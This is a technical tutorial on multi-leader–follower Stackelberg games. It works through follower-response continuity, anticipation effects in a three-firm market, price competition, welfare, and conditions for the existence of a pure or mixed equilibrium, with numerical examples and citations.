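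Whether the kink matters depends on how close the leaders' total output is to it. In the market, the kink is at a total of 12, and the leaders' equilibrium total is 8. A leader considering small changes from its output of 4 can use the derivative formula. A leader considering an output above 8 has to use the formula with the maximum, because the total would pass 12 if the other leader stayed at 4.

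### Followers that fail the test

If Y is compact and doesn't depend on x, and g is continuous, then a unique response is continuous. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) derives this from a theorem of Claude Berge. This holds because, when a sequence of lists approaches x, any choice the responses approach must be optimal at x. The only optimal choice there is y(x), so the responses approach y(x).

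But a unique, continuous response may not be Lipschitz. Let one leader choose a number x, and let the follower have cost y⁴/4 − xy. Setting the derivative y³ − x to zero gives the only minimiser, y = x^(1/3), which is too steep near x = 0 to have a Lipschitz constant. At x = 0, the cost is so flat near its minimum that moving x to 0.001 moves the response from 0 to 0.1, a hundred times as far. The second derivative, 3y², is zero at y = 0, so μ can't be positive and g_yy has no inverse there.

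*Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies such followers, with y⁴/4 − y sin x as an example. It assumes that the follower's cost at z exceeds its tangent at y by at least a constant times |z − y|ᵖ, for some p of 2 or more. The response is then *Hölder continuous*, meaning that it moves by at most a constant times the leader's change raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This power is 1 for p = 2, so the response is Lipschitz again, and 1/3 for p = 4, as in the example.

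*Convergent Semidefinite Programming Relaxations for Global Bilevel Polynomial Optimization Problems* (2015) gives a Hölder property at each point for followers with polynomial costs and polynomial constraints that don't depend on x. The power depends only on the polynomials' degrees and the number of variables. The paper also gives an example of a follower outside this class whose response isn't Hölder continuous at 0 for any power.

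The response may fail to be Lipschitz only at points the leaders can't choose. If the leader in the y⁴/4 − xy example can only choose x of 1 or more, the follower never goes below 1. The second derivative in y is then at least 3, so the response has a Lipschitz constant of 1/3. A leader's payoff can also be smooth when the response isn't Lipschitz. In the example of Wu and colleagues, the leader's cost is y³ and the follower's response satisfies y³ = sin x, so the cost is sin x, which is smooth.

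A linear follower cost has no curvature. Suppose the cost is (x₁ + x₂ − 1)y, where y can be anything from 0 to 1. The follower picks 1 if the leaders' total is below 1 and 0 if it is above. At exactly 1 it is indifferent among all its choices, so the model needs a tie-breaking rule. Adding a small curved term, 0.005y², makes the response unique and Lipschitz, but the Lipschitz constant is about 141, and the response falls from 1 to 0 as the total rises from 0.99 to 1. This follower passes the test, but the resulting error bounds are too weak to be of much use.

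When a follower has finitely many actions, its best response also jumps. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) divides the leader's strategies into regions where the followers' best actions stay the same. The leader's expected utility is linear within each region and can jump at the border between regions.

The bound can fail when the follower's constraints depend on the leaders' choices, even if the cost is strongly convex. Suppose the follower minimises ½y² subject to y ≥ 5x. The follower's response is max(0, 5x), but the leader's choice doesn't appear in the cost, so L = 0, and applying the theorem carelessly would imply that the response never changes. The proof fails at its first step, which requires each response to be feasible under the other list of leaders' choices. Such constraints arise whenever a buyer can't take more from a seller than the seller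 has offered.

If only the position of the constraint moves, a change of variable fixes the argument. In this example, the follower can choose the excess z = y − 5x, subject only to z ≥ 0. The cost is then ½(5x + z)², with μ = 1 and L = 5. The excess moves at most 5 times as fast as x, so y moves at most 10 times as fast as x. This bound is valid, although the true figure is 5.

With other moving constraints, the follower's response can jump even though it is unique everywhere. Let x and y lie between 0 and 1, and let the follower minimise ½(y − 1)² subject to xy ≤ 0. At x = 0 the constraint holds for every y, so the follower picks y = 1. At any positive x, however small, the follower has to pick y = 0.

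A follower that fails the L/μ test can still have a Lipschitz response. For example, the cost |y − x| has no curvature away from its corner at y = x, but the follower's best response is y = x. *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) proves that the follower's set of best responses is Lipschitz under either of two conditions. One requires the cost to rise at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest best response, as |y − x| does.

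Hori, Okuno and Fukuda (2026), in *A Regularized Nikaido–Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader–Follower Games*, describe assuming a unique response as practically the same as assuming strong convexity or monotonicity. The two are not equivalent, since a follower with cost y⁴/4 − xy has a unique response to every x even though the cost is not strongly convex in y. Still, strong convexity is the condition that a modeller can most easily check from second derivatives, and it also gives the Lipschitz constant.

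### What the leaders' payoffs inherit

A unique follower response makes each leader's cost well defined. If the response and fᵢ are continuous, the reduced cost Fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x, y(x)) is continuous, so a leader with a compact set of choices always has a best reply to its rivals. If the response jumps, a leader may want to get as close to the jump as possible without reaching it, so it has no best choice.

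The Lipschitz constant adds numbers to this. Suppose that fᵢ has Lipschitz constant M₁ in all its variables together, and that the response has constant M₂. For any two lists x and x′,

|Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x′)| ≤ M₁√(|x − x′|² + |y(x) − y(x′)|²).

The second distance is at most M₂|x − x′|. Substituting this and taking |x − x′| out of the square root gives

|Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x′)| ≤ M₁√(1 + M₂²) |x − x′|.

Morri and colleagues use this bound to compare a leader's cost at two equilibria, one where the leaders know the follower's response and one where they rely on conjectures.

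In the three-firm market, a leader's best output is never more than 6, so we can limit all three firms to outputs from 0 to 6. The gradient of f₁ has components 2x₁ + x₂ + y − 12, x₁ and x₁. It is longest when every firm makes 6, which gives M₁ = √216, or about 14.7. With M₂ = √2/2, the bound is exactly 18, but the reduced cost never changes by more than 6 per unit. The bound is three times too high because it allows for all three firms making 6, but the follower makes 0 when both leaders make 6.

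A typical use is to check a computer search, which often restricts each leader to a finite grid of choices, such as outputs in steps of 0.1. Let R = M₁√(1 + M₂²), and suppose every possible choice lies within a distance h of a grid point. Suppose also that the search has found a grid point for each leader such that no leader gains by switching to another grid point. Rounding any off-grid choice to the nearest grid point changes the leader's cost by at most Rh, and that grid point is no better than the leader's current choice. So no leader can gain more than Rh by leaving the grid. Wang uses the same reasoning to limit the loss from replacing an action with the nearest permitted one.

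With steps of 0.1, h is 0.05 and the market's bound is 0.9, compared with a profit of 8. With steps of 0.01, the bound is 0.09. The real loss is far smaller because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. If its rival makes 4, a leader that makes 4.05 instead of 4 loses only 0.00125. The bound limits what a leader can gain by deviating, but it doesn't guarantee that the list found is close to an exact equilibrium, or that the search will find a list at all. If a game with continuous payoffs and compact choice sets has no pure equilibrium, no sufficiently fine grid has one either.

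Without a Lipschitz constant, a grid can need far more points. If the response behaves like x^(1/3), the grid must be a thousand times finer to cut the follower's possible movement between grid points to a tenth. If the response jumps, the nearest grid point may lie on the other side of the jump, however fine the grid.

Strong convexity also bounds the error when a follower, or a program standing in for it, finds only an approximate best response. If the follower's cost is within δ of the minimum, its choice is within √(2δ/μ) of the true best response. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) applies this inequality to an approximate response whose cost exceeds the minimum by at most τ log n, where n is the number of components in the follower's choice and τ controls the accuracy.

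Because of the square root, a shortfall in profit too small for the follower to care about can still matter to the leaders. When the two leaders produce 4 each, the follower does best by producing 2, which earns it 4. If it produces 2.1 instead, it earns 3.99, but each leader's profit drops from 8 to 7.6.

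## Working out how anticipation changes the leaders' choices

In the three-firm market, a leader that makes one more unit can expect the follower to make half a unit less. The leader needs only this slope from the follower's problem to judge a small change in its own output. It then uses its own payoff to work out what it gains from the extra unit and from the follower's cut.

### The two parts of a leader's marginal payoff

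Write πᵢ(x, y) for leader i's payoff, which is the negative of its cost fᵢ. Replacing y with the response y(x) gives leader i's payoff in the reduced game, πᵢ(x, y(x)). If the response is differentiable and the leader's best choice isn't at the edge of its set, the chain rule gives the first-order condition

∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ + (∂πᵢ/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) = 0.

The first term is the *direct effect*, which is what the leader gains from a small increase in xᵢ if the follower doesn't react. The second is the *anticipation term*, which is the sensitivity of the leader's payoff to the follower's choice y, multiplied by the sensitivity of y to xᵢ. If y has several components, the anticipation term is the sum of these products over all components. In simultaneous play, a leader chooses xᵢ so that the direct effect alone is zero.

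The anticipation term is zero if the follower doesn't react to the leader's choice. It is also zero if the leader and the follower have the same payoff function and the follower's best choice is in the interior of its feasible set. In that case, the follower chooses a y at which the derivative of the shared payoff with respect to y is zero, so a small change in y has no first-order effect on the leader's payoff.

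To see which way anticipation pushes a leader, start from an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The direct effect is zero there, so the sign of the anticipation term decides whether the leader wants to do more or less, as long as its rivals stay where they are:

| | Follower does more when the leader does more | Follower does less when the leader does more |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader gains when the follower does more** | Leader does more | Leader does less |
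| **Leader loses when the follower does more** | Leader does less | Leader does more |

Output competition belongs in the bottom right cell, because the follower's output lowers the price and the follower cuts back when a leader expands. Price competition usually belongs in the top left, because a higher price at the follower's shop sends customers to the leaders, and the follower tends to raise its price when a leader does. Lobbying can belong in the bottom left, if a leader's campaign provokes the follower into spending more against it.

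For the top right cell, suppose one leader and one follower pay for a campaign that advertises a product they both sell. If they contribute S in total, each gains 6S − S²/2 and pays half the square of its own contribution. When they choose at the same time, each contributes 2. The follower's best response to a leader's contribution of x is (6 − x)/2, so if the leader gives less, the follower makes up half the difference. Moving first therefore lets the leader gain by committing to a smaller contribution. The leader gives 1.2, the follower gives 2.4, and the leader's payoff rises from 14 to 14.4.

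### Solving the three-firm market

Leader 1 earns x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂ − y). Its direct effect is 12 − 2x₁ − x₂ − y. Its sensitivity to the follower's output is −x₁, because each unit the follower adds takes 1 off the price of everything leader 1 sells. The slope of the response is −½, so the anticipation term is x₁/2 and the first-order condition is

12 − 2x₁ − x₂ − y + x₁/2 = 0.

Substituting y = (12 − x₁ − x₂)/2 turns this into x₁ = (12 − x₂)/2, the same best output as before, so each leader again produces 4 and the follower 2, at a price of 2. At these outputs the direct effect is −2 and the anticipation term is +2. A leader would cut its output if the follower's were fixed, but the follower would replace half of any cut.

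A modeller who sets only the direct effect to zero and then substitutes the follower's response gets the simultaneous-move output of 3, even though the calculation uses the response function. Substituting y(x) into the leader's profit before differentiating avoids this mistake.

The method also works when the follower's response has no formula. When the leaders make 4 each, the follower with production costs of eʸ − 1 makes about 0.84, and its response has a slope of about −0.23. Each leader's direct effect is −0.84, and its anticipation term is 4 × 0.23, or about 0.93. The sum is slightly positive, so 4 is slightly too low. Solving the conditions numerically gives about 4.04 for each leader and 0.82 for the follower.

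The table of signs holds the other leaders' choices fixed, but in equilibrium those choices change too. Suppose firm 1 pays 2 per unit to produce, while the other two firms still pay nothing. In simultaneous play, firm 1 produces 1.5 units and the other two produce 3.5 each. When firms 1 and 2 lead, firm 1 produces only 1.33, even though its anticipation term is positive. Firm 2 expands to 5.33, which lowers the price so much that firm 1 does better by producing less. Firm 1's profit falls from 2.25 to 0.89.

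### Why leading can be a trap

With equal costs, each of the two leaders earns 8, less than the 9 it would earn in simultaneous play. Yet each would choose to lead if it could. To see why, suppose firm 1 leads alone and firms 2 and 3 follow. The followers see x₁ and then compete with each other, so each produces (12 − x₁)/3, and the price is also (12 − x₁)/3. Firm 1's profit is x₁(12 − x₁)/3, which is highest at x₁ = 6. Each follower then produces 2 and the price is 2, so firm 1 earns 12 and each follower earns 4.

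Now let firms 1 and 2 each decide whether to lead or wait, while firm 3 always waits. Everyone sees who is leading before anyone chooses an output. The profits of firms 1 and 2 are:

| | Firm 2 leads | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 leads** | 8, 8 | 12, 4 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 4, 12 | 9, 9 |

Firm 1 earns more by leading whatever firm 2 does. It earns 8 instead of 4 if firm 2 leads, and 12 instead of 9 if firm 2 waits. The same is true of firm 2, so both lead and earn 8 each, although each would earn 9 if both waited. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player has one choice that is always better for it, but both are worse off when both make that choice than when neither does.

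The trap depends on firm 3 having to follow. If firm 3 could also choose to lead, it would earn 9 by joining the other two and 4 by waiting. All three would then lead, which is the same as simultaneous play, and each would earn 9 again.

The outcome also depends on the rules of the timing game. *Welfare-Improving Effect of a Small Number of Followers in a Stackelberg Model* (Ino and Matsumura, 2015) cites a 1999 result by Matsumura in which exactly one follower emerges when firms choose their own timing. The three-firm market has such an outcome if firms can't see who else is moving early. Suppose firms 1 and 2 commit to 4 each, expecting firm 3 to wait. Firm 3's best output is 2 whether it commits early or late, so it gains nothing by committing early. If firm 1 waited instead, it would share the market left by firm 2 with firm 3 and earn about 7.1 instead of 8. No firm gains by changing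 its timing, so firms 1 and 2 remain stuck as leaders.

### More leaders and more followers

With n leaders and one follower, let Q be the leaders' total output. The follower makes (12 − Q)/2, which is also the price, so a leader making xᵢ earns xᵢ(12 − Q)/2. The leader's first-order condition is xᵢ = 12 − Q, so every leader makes the same amount, 12/(n + 1), and earns 72/(n + 1)². If all n + 1 firms chose at the same time, each would earn 144/(n + 2)².

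| Leaders | Each leader's output | Each leader's profit | Follower's profit | Each firm's profit in simultaneous play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5.76 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |

A leader gains from leading if (n + 2)² is greater than 2(n + 1)², which is true only when n is less than √2, so only a lone leader gains. Each leader still earns twice as much as the follower, however many leaders there are, so a firm would always rather be a leader than the follower. But with two or more leaders, it would prefer a market where nobody leads.

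The leaders' combined profit explains why. If they make Q in total, it is Q(12 − Q)/2 whether they move first or at the same time as the follower, because the follower's output is a best response in both cases. This profit is highest at Q = 6. In simultaneous play, a single would-be leader makes 4, so it can gain by expanding. Two would-be leaders already make 6 between them, which is the best they could do together even with the power to commit, but leading raises their total to 8. Three would-be leaders already make too much at 7.2, and leading raises their total to 9.

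Each leader produces too much because, when the price falls, it counts the loss on its own sales but not on its rivals'. One extra unit lowers the price by half a unit after the follower has reacted. With many leaders, each leader's output changes only slightly, but the combined effect on price is large. Ten leaders make 1.09 each instead of 1, which lowers the price from 1 to about 0.55, so each leader loses about 40% of its profit.

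More followers make leading more attractive. *Stackelberg Independence* gives a formula for markets with a straight-line demand curve and identical constant costs. In this market, each of m leaders produces 12/(m + 1), and each of k followers produces that amount divided by k + 1. Each leader's profit is therefore 144/((m + 1)²(k + 1)), compared with 144/(m + k + 1)² in simultaneous play, so leaders gain only if k + 1 is greater than m². Two leaders with three followers break even, at 4 each. With four followers, each leader earns 3.2 instead of about 2.9. The two-leader trap therefore occurs in markets with few followers, including every market with only one.

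The anticipation term explains why the two leaders produce 4 units each with or without a follower. Without firm 3, the price would be 4 and each leader's direct effect would be zero. Firm 3 adds 2 units, which lowers both the price and the direct effect by 2. Its presence also creates an anticipation term of 2, which exactly offsets the fall in the direct effect.

Small changes to the model break this balance. If it costs the follower 1.5 to produce each unit and the leaders still have no costs, the price after the follower's response is (13.5 − Q)/2. Each leader now produces 4.5 units, more than it would with no follower. *Stackelberg Independence* proves that the property also fails when demand isn't a straight line, when marginal costs vary with output, or when the firms' products differ.

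One of its examples adds a slight wave to a straight demand curve. The wave never moves the price by more than 2.3% of its highest value, but it changes the slope by up to 29%. With this curve, a lone leader noticeably raises or lowers its output when a follower arrives, depending on which way the wave runs. A modeller who estimates demand from data can therefore fit the observed prices well and still get the anticipation term wrong, because that term depends on slopes.

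### When firms set prices

Price competition changes who benefits from leading. Suppose three firms sell similar but not identical products, have no costs, and set prices instead of outputs. Firm i sells

12 − pᵢ + ¼ × (the sum of the other two prices).

If all three choose at once, each charges 8, sells 8 and earns 64.

Now let firms 1 and 2 set their prices first. Firm 3's best price is 6 + (p₁ + p₂)/8, so it raises its price by an eighth of any increase by a leader. Leader 1 earns p₁/4 more for each unit by which firm 3 raises its price. Its anticipation term is therefore p₁/4 × 1/8, or p₁/32, and its first-order condition is

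12 − 2p₁ + (p₂ + p₃)/4 + p₁/32 = 0.

Substituting firm 3's response and setting p₁ = p₂ gives p₁ = 432/53, or about 8.15. The follower charges about 8.04 and earns about 64.6, while each leader earns about 64.4. All three firms gain, and the follower gains the most because it can undercut the leaders after they commit to higher prices.

The gains are small because the anticipation term is small. It is 0.25 at a price of 8, compared with 1.5 in the output game at the simultaneous outputs of 3. Leaving out the follower's reaction would put the leaders' prices off by about 2% in this pricing model and their outputs off by 25% in the output model.

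The decision whether to lead also changes. If firm 1 leads alone, it charges about 8.31 and earns 64.09, while firms 2 and 3 charge about 8.04 and earn 64.71 each. With firm 3 always waiting, the profits of firms 1 and 2 are:

| | Firm 2 leads | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 leads** | 64.36, 64.36 | 64.09, 64.71 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 64.71, 64.09 | 64, 64 |

Firm 1 wants to lead if firm 2 waits, and to wait if firm 2 leads. So there are two pure equilibria, each with one leader, and each firm prefers the one where the other leads. The game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms do better when both lead than when both wait.

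The difference comes from how the leaders affect each other. When leaders set outputs, anticipation makes each one produce more, which lowers the price the other gets. When they set prices, anticipation makes each one charge more, which sends customers to the other. Economists call outputs in markets like the first *strategic substitutes*, because a firm's best output falls when its rivals produce more. Prices in markets like the second are *strategic complements*, because a firm's best price rises with its rivals' prices.

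### What buyers gain

In the output game, the profit the leaders lose goes to buyers, who gain more than the firms lose. When all three firms move at once, they make 9 and earn 27 in total. Buyers gain 40.5, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With two leaders, output is 10, the firms earn 20 and buyers gain 50. *Welfare*, the combined benefit to firms and buyers, rises from 67.5 to 70. Welfare is also 70 with one leader and two followers, because total output is again 10.

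Daughety proved a general version of this in 1990. As Ino and Matsumura describe it, he considered N identical firms with linear demand and costs, of which m lead and the rest follow. Welfare is the same whether no firm leads or every firm does, since all firms move simultaneously in both cases, and it is higher for any number of leaders in between.

In the three-firm market, leadership lowers the price buyers pay but raises the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, a common measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. A high value normally suggests too little competition. The index is 0.33 in simultaneous play, 0.36 with two leaders and 0.44 with one.

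Daughety's result depends on constant marginal costs. If each extra unit costs more than the last, producing a given total is cheapest when identical firms split it equally. Leadership makes the split unequal, which raises the total cost. Levin showed in 1988 that with one leader and several followers, this extra cost can outweigh the benefit of higher output.

For example, suppose ten firms face the same demand and producing x costs a firm x²/2. If all ten choose simultaneously, each produces 1 and welfare is 65. If one firm leads and nine follow, the leader produces 1.6, the followers produce about 0.95 each, and welfare falls to 64.91. If nine lead and one follows, the leaders produce about 1.04 each, the follower produces 0.87, and welfare rises to 65.21.

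Ino and Matsumura prove that, starting from simultaneous play, turning a small number of firms into followers raises welfare, whereas turning a small number into leaders may not. They explain that a lone leader makes the whole increase in production itself, while with a single follower the increase is spread over all the other firms. The result holds whenever price falls as output rises, a firm's marginal revenue falls as its rivals produce more, and marginal cost doesn't fall faster than price.

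The proof allows fractional numbers of firms, so its result describes the first small step away from simultaneous play and may not apply to the full step to one follower. The paper reports a similar contrast for whole numbers of firms when demand is linear and costs are quadratic.

The number of followers may also change over time. In *How Many Firms Should Be Leaders?*, Ino and Matsumura (2012) let followers enter freely and find that leadership then raises welfare whatever the number of leaders.

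### Beyond straight-line demand

The examples so far use straight lines or simple curves, but researchers have also looked for general conditions under which the leaders' first-order conditions have exactly one solution. Sherali's 1984 paper, *A Multiple Leader Stackelberg Model and Analysis*, gives conditions under which the followers' reaction curve is differentiable and convex. According to Julien's *On Noncooperative Oligopoly Equilibrium in the Multiple Leader-Follower Game* (2016), Sherali proved that a unique equilibrium exists if the leaders have identical convex costs. DeMiguel and Xu later let the leaders' costs differ, but they had to assume that the followers' combined response is convex. Because this response isn't always convex, they resorted to assuming linear demand.

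The shape of the response matters because the follower's slope can change as a leader expands. If the price falls by 1 for each extra unit and the leader has no costs, the second derivative of its profit is

−2 − 2y′ − xᵢy″,

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of the response with respect to the leader's output. The follower normally replaces less than a full unit for each unit the leader cuts, so y′ is above −1 and the first two terms add up to a negative number. A convex response has y″ ≥ 0, so the last term can only help. The leader's profit is then concave, and a point that meets its first-order condition is its best choice against the given rivals.

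If the response is concave, y″ is negative and the last term is positive, which makes profit less concave. The follower with costs of eʸ − 1 has such a response. At the leaders' equilibrium output of 4.04, the first two terms add up to about −1.53 and the last is about +0.12. Profit is still concave there, but a more sharply curved response could change that.

Julien aims for weaker conditions and allows both leaders and followers to have different costs. He writes the leader's first-order condition as

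p + (1 + ν)xᵢp′ = cᵢ′,

where p is the price, p′ is its slope as total output rises, cᵢ′ is the leader's marginal cost, and ν is the slope of the followers' combined response. Since ν lies between −1 and 0, a leader expects its own output to lower the price by less than it would in simultaneous play. In the three-firm market, ν is −½ and p′ is −1, so the condition is simply p = xᵢ/2, which is true at a price of 2 and an output of 4.

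He proves that an equilibrium with positive outputs exists and is unique if marginal revenue falls as the industry produces more, the price of the first unit is above every firm's initial marginal cost, and any marginal costs that fall as a firm grows don't fall too quickly. Much of the argument concerns whether several followers' responses are consistent with one another, a problem that doesn't arise with one follower.

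However, the proof has a gap. When Julien differentiates the leader's first-order condition a second time, he treats ν as a constant, which drops the term containing y″. This is harmless if the followers' combined response is a straight line, as it is with linear demand and quadratic costs when every follower stays in the market. If the response is curved, his conditions alone don't guarantee that a leader's profit is concave. A modeller with such a follower should compute the full second derivative, including the y″ term, over the whole range of outputs a leader might choose.

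## Testing whether an equilibrium exists and whether it is the only one

Some games among leaders have no pure equilibrium, even when the follower passes every test. The best-known example comes from Pang and Fukushima (2005), in *Quasi-variational inequalities, generalized Nash equilibria, and multi-leader-follower games*. Two leaders each choose a number from 0 to 1, and the follower's response is the kinked function y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). The leaders' costs are

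- leader 1: ½x₁ + y
- leader 2: −½x₂ − y

In one example, a stockpile needs at least 1 unit, and the follower adds whatever is still missing after the leaders have contributed. Leader 1 pays ½ for each unit it adds and 1 for each unit the follower adds. Leader 2 earns ½ for each unit it adds and 1 for each unit the follower adds.

While the stockpile holds less than 1 unit, leader 1 pays ½ per unit to add to it and saves 1 per unit. Once the stockpile holds 1 unit, adding more saves nothing. So leader 1's best response is to add whatever leader 2 leaves out, x₁ = 1 − x₂.

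Leader 2 has the opposite incentives. Each unit it adds earns it ½, but until the stockpile is full, that unit also replaces one from the follower that would have earned leader 2 a payoff of 1. Leader 2 therefore does best by adding either 0 or 1. Adding 0 earns it 1 − x₁ and adding 1 earns it ½, so it chooses 0 if x₁ is below ½ and 1 if x₁ is above ½. If x₁ is exactly ½, it is indifferent.

No pair of choices is a best response for both leaders. If leader 2 adds nothing, leader 1 adds 1, and leader 2 then prefers to add 1. If leader 2 adds 1, leader 1 adds nothing, and leader 2 then prefers to add nothing.

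The conflict is easier to see if we rewrite the costs. Leader 1 doesn't control x₂, so adding ½x₂ to its cost doesn't change its decisions. Likewise, we can subtract ½x₁ from leader 2's cost. Leader 1's cost is then ½ + ½|x₁ + x₂ − 1|, and leader 2's is the negative of that. Leader 1 wants x₁ + x₂ to equal 1, and leader 2 wants it to be as far from 1 as possible. No pair of definite choices can satisfy both, just as no pair could satisfy the vendor and the customer in the inspection game.

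The standard assumptions don't guarantee a pure equilibrium. A game with two leaders can lack one even when the follower has a single best response y to every pair of leaders' choices x₁ and x₂, and that response is Lipschitz. This can happen even if the leaders' costs are linear in x₁, x₂ and y and their choice sets are compact and convex.

### Where the existence proof breaks down

The usual proof that an equilibrium exists assigns to each list of leaders' choices the set of all lists made up of best replies to those choices. An equilibrium is a list that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists if the lists form a compact convex set, each assigned set is nonempty and convex, and the assignment has a closed graph, which means that limits of best replies are also best replies.

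The stockpile game fails only the condition that the assigned sets be convex. When x₁ is ½, leader 2's best responses are 0 and 1 but nothing between them. On a graph of x₂ against x₁, leader 1's best responses form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Leader 2's form two separate segments, one along the bottom edge from x₁ = 0 to ½ and one along the top edge from ½ to 1. Leader 1's line passes between these segments at (½, ½) without meeting either, so the game has no equilibrium.

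If leader 2's reduced cost were convex in x₂, there would be no gap, because every point between two minimisers of a convex function is also a minimiser. But at x₁ = ½, leader 2's cost is −½ at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and rises to −¼ at x₂ = ½, so it is not convex. The response y(x) is convex, but it enters leader 2's cost with a minus sign, which makes that term concave.

There is no pure equilibrium even if we smooth out the kink by replacing the response with the approximation that Herty and colleagues use, with ε = 0.01. Leader 1 still brings the total to exactly 1, and leader 2 still prefers one of the ends.

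Keeping the kink and giving leader 2 an extra cost of ½qx₂² doesn't help either, however large q is, because the added curvature can't remove the kink that makes leader 2's cost nonconvex. Leader 1 still brings the total to 1, and leader 2 then gains by slightly reducing x₂ if it is positive or slightly increasing it if it is zero, so there is still no equilibrium.

### Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium

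The convexity theorem says that the leaders' game has at least one pure equilibrium if

- each leader's choice set is nonempty, compact and convex;
- each leader's reduced cost, Fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x, y(x)), is continuous in all the leaders' choices;
- each Fᵢ is convex in leader i's own choice, whatever the other leaders choose.

Hu and Fukushima, in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Computation of Robust Nash Equilibria*, base their existence results on this theorem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solution Concepts* (2024) gives a more general version, in which each player's payoff only has to be quasi-concave in that player's own choice. For a cost that depends on a single number, the equivalent condition is that the cost never rises and then falls as the number increases. Leader 2's cost in the stockpile game does rise and then fall, so it fails this condition.

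The theorem is about Fᵢ, which already includes the follower's reaction, and a modeller usually starts with fᵢ and y(x). With the rivals' choices fixed, Fᵢ is convex in xᵢ if

1. fᵢ is convex in xᵢ and y together;
2. fᵢ never falls when y rises;
3. y(x) is convex in xᵢ.

To see why, take two choices a and b for leader i, with midpoint m. By condition 3, the response at m is no higher than the average of the responses at a and b. By condition 2, replacing the response at m with that average can't lower the leader's cost. By condition 1, the resulting cost is at most the average of the costs at a and b. The same argument works for any other point between a and b. If y has several components, conditions 2 and 3 must hold for each.

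For a leader that benefits from the follower's action, conditions 2 and 3 are reversed, so that fᵢ never rises with y and the response is concave in xᵢ. If the response is a straight line in xᵢ over the leader's whole range, condition 1 is enough. In the stockpile game, leader 1 meets all three conditions. Leader 2 meets conditions 1 and 3 but fails condition 2 because its cost falls as y rises, and this failure alone leaves the game without an equilibrium.

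Herty and colleagues apply this reasoning to a family of games with quadratic costs. The follower's response is their formula max(Q⁻¹b(x), l(x)), and leader i's cost is

½xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ + cᵢᵀxᵢ + aᵀy,

where Qᵢ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and the weights in a are zero or positive and the same for every leader. If every component of b and l is convex, so is every component of the response, because the larger of two convex functions is convex. Each leader's reduced cost is then convex too, and an equilibrium exists when the choice sets are compact and convex. The stockpile game doesn't belong to this family, since the weight on y is 1 for leader 1 and −1 for leader 2.

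The three-firm market has an equilibrium even though it meets only two of the three conditions. Leader 1's cost is x₁(x₁ + x₂ + y − 12), which rises with y, and the follower's response is convex, so conditions 2 and 3 hold. Condition 1 fails because of the product x₁y. With x₂ = 0, the cost is −6 when x₁ = 1 and y = 5, −14 when x₁ = 2 and y = 3, and −24 when x₁ = 3 and y = 1. Condition 1 requires the second value to be no higher than the average of the other two, but −14 is higher than −15.

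In those three cases, the follower would cut its output by two units for every unit the leader adds. The actual follower cuts by only half a unit, so the leader never reaches this part of its cost function. Its reduced cost is −½x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂) when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12 and x₁(x₁ + x₂ − 12) when the total is larger. Both pieces are convex in x₁, and the slope rises from x₁/2 to x₁ where they join, so the reduced cost is convex and the theorem still applies.

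If one of the three conditions fails, the next step is to check Fᵢ directly. Its second derivative must not be negative anywhere, and its slope must not drop at any kink. The check has to cover the leader's whole range, because a leader can detect the hump in the stockpile game only by comparing choices on both sides of it.

### Equilibrium when best responses are missing

Convexity and continuity are sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium. In *Capacity and Price Competition in Markets with Congestion Effects*, Harks and Schedel (2019) study firms, such as toll road operators and cloud computing providers, that each choose a capacity and a price up to a fixed cap. A fixed number of customers then choose the firms with the lowest sum of price and congestion. If at least one firm offers capacity, the customers' choices minimise a strictly convex function, so together they act as one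 follower with a unique response.

A firm has no best response when none of its rivals offers any capacity. Any amount above zero then attracts every customer to the firm, because congestion elsewhere is infinite. The firm charges the highest price allowed and wants to install as little capacity as possible, but its profit drops abruptly to zero if it installs none.

Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply when a firm has no best response to some of its rivals' choices. Harks and Schedel instead work out exactly when best responses exist and use a theorem by McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky that doesn't require profits to be continuous or quasi-concave. Roughly, for every list of the firms' choices that isn't an equilibrium, each firm must have choices that secure it a certain profit even if its rivals deviate slightly from the list. At every nearby list, at least one firm's choice must also be clearly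 separate from the choices that secure it that profit.

The congestion game meets these requirements when congestion rises in proportion to the number of customers and falls in proportion to capacity. It therefore has a pure equilibrium, which is essentially unique. This equilibrium can be arbitrarily inefficient compared with the best possible arrangement.

### Equilibria in which leaders randomise

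If a leader's only best replies are 0 and 1, no choice in between is as good, but the leader can randomise between the two. A player's expected cost is linear in the probabilities it assigns, so any mixture of best replies is also a best reply, which makes the set of best replies convex. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extends Kakutani's theorem to the spaces needed for this argument, so a game with compact choice sets and continuous payoffs always has an equilibrium if players may randomise. When the follower's response is Lipschitz and the leaders' costs are continuous, the reduced game meets these conditions and therefore has an equilibrium, at least in mixed strategies.

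In the stockpile game, suppose leader 2 adds 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. If leader 1 adds x₁, it pays 1 − ½x₁ when leader 2 adds 0 and ½x₁ when leader 2 adds 1. The average is ½ for every x₁, so ½ is as good a choice as any for leader 1. If leader 1 adds ½, leader 2 earns ½ by adding either 0 or 1 and less by adding any amount in between, so it is willing to choose randomly between 0 and 1. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

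This equilibrium is not the only one, because leader 1 can also randomise as long as its choices average ½. Leader 2, however, must choose 0 and 1 with equal probability, or leader 1 would no longer be willing to average ½.

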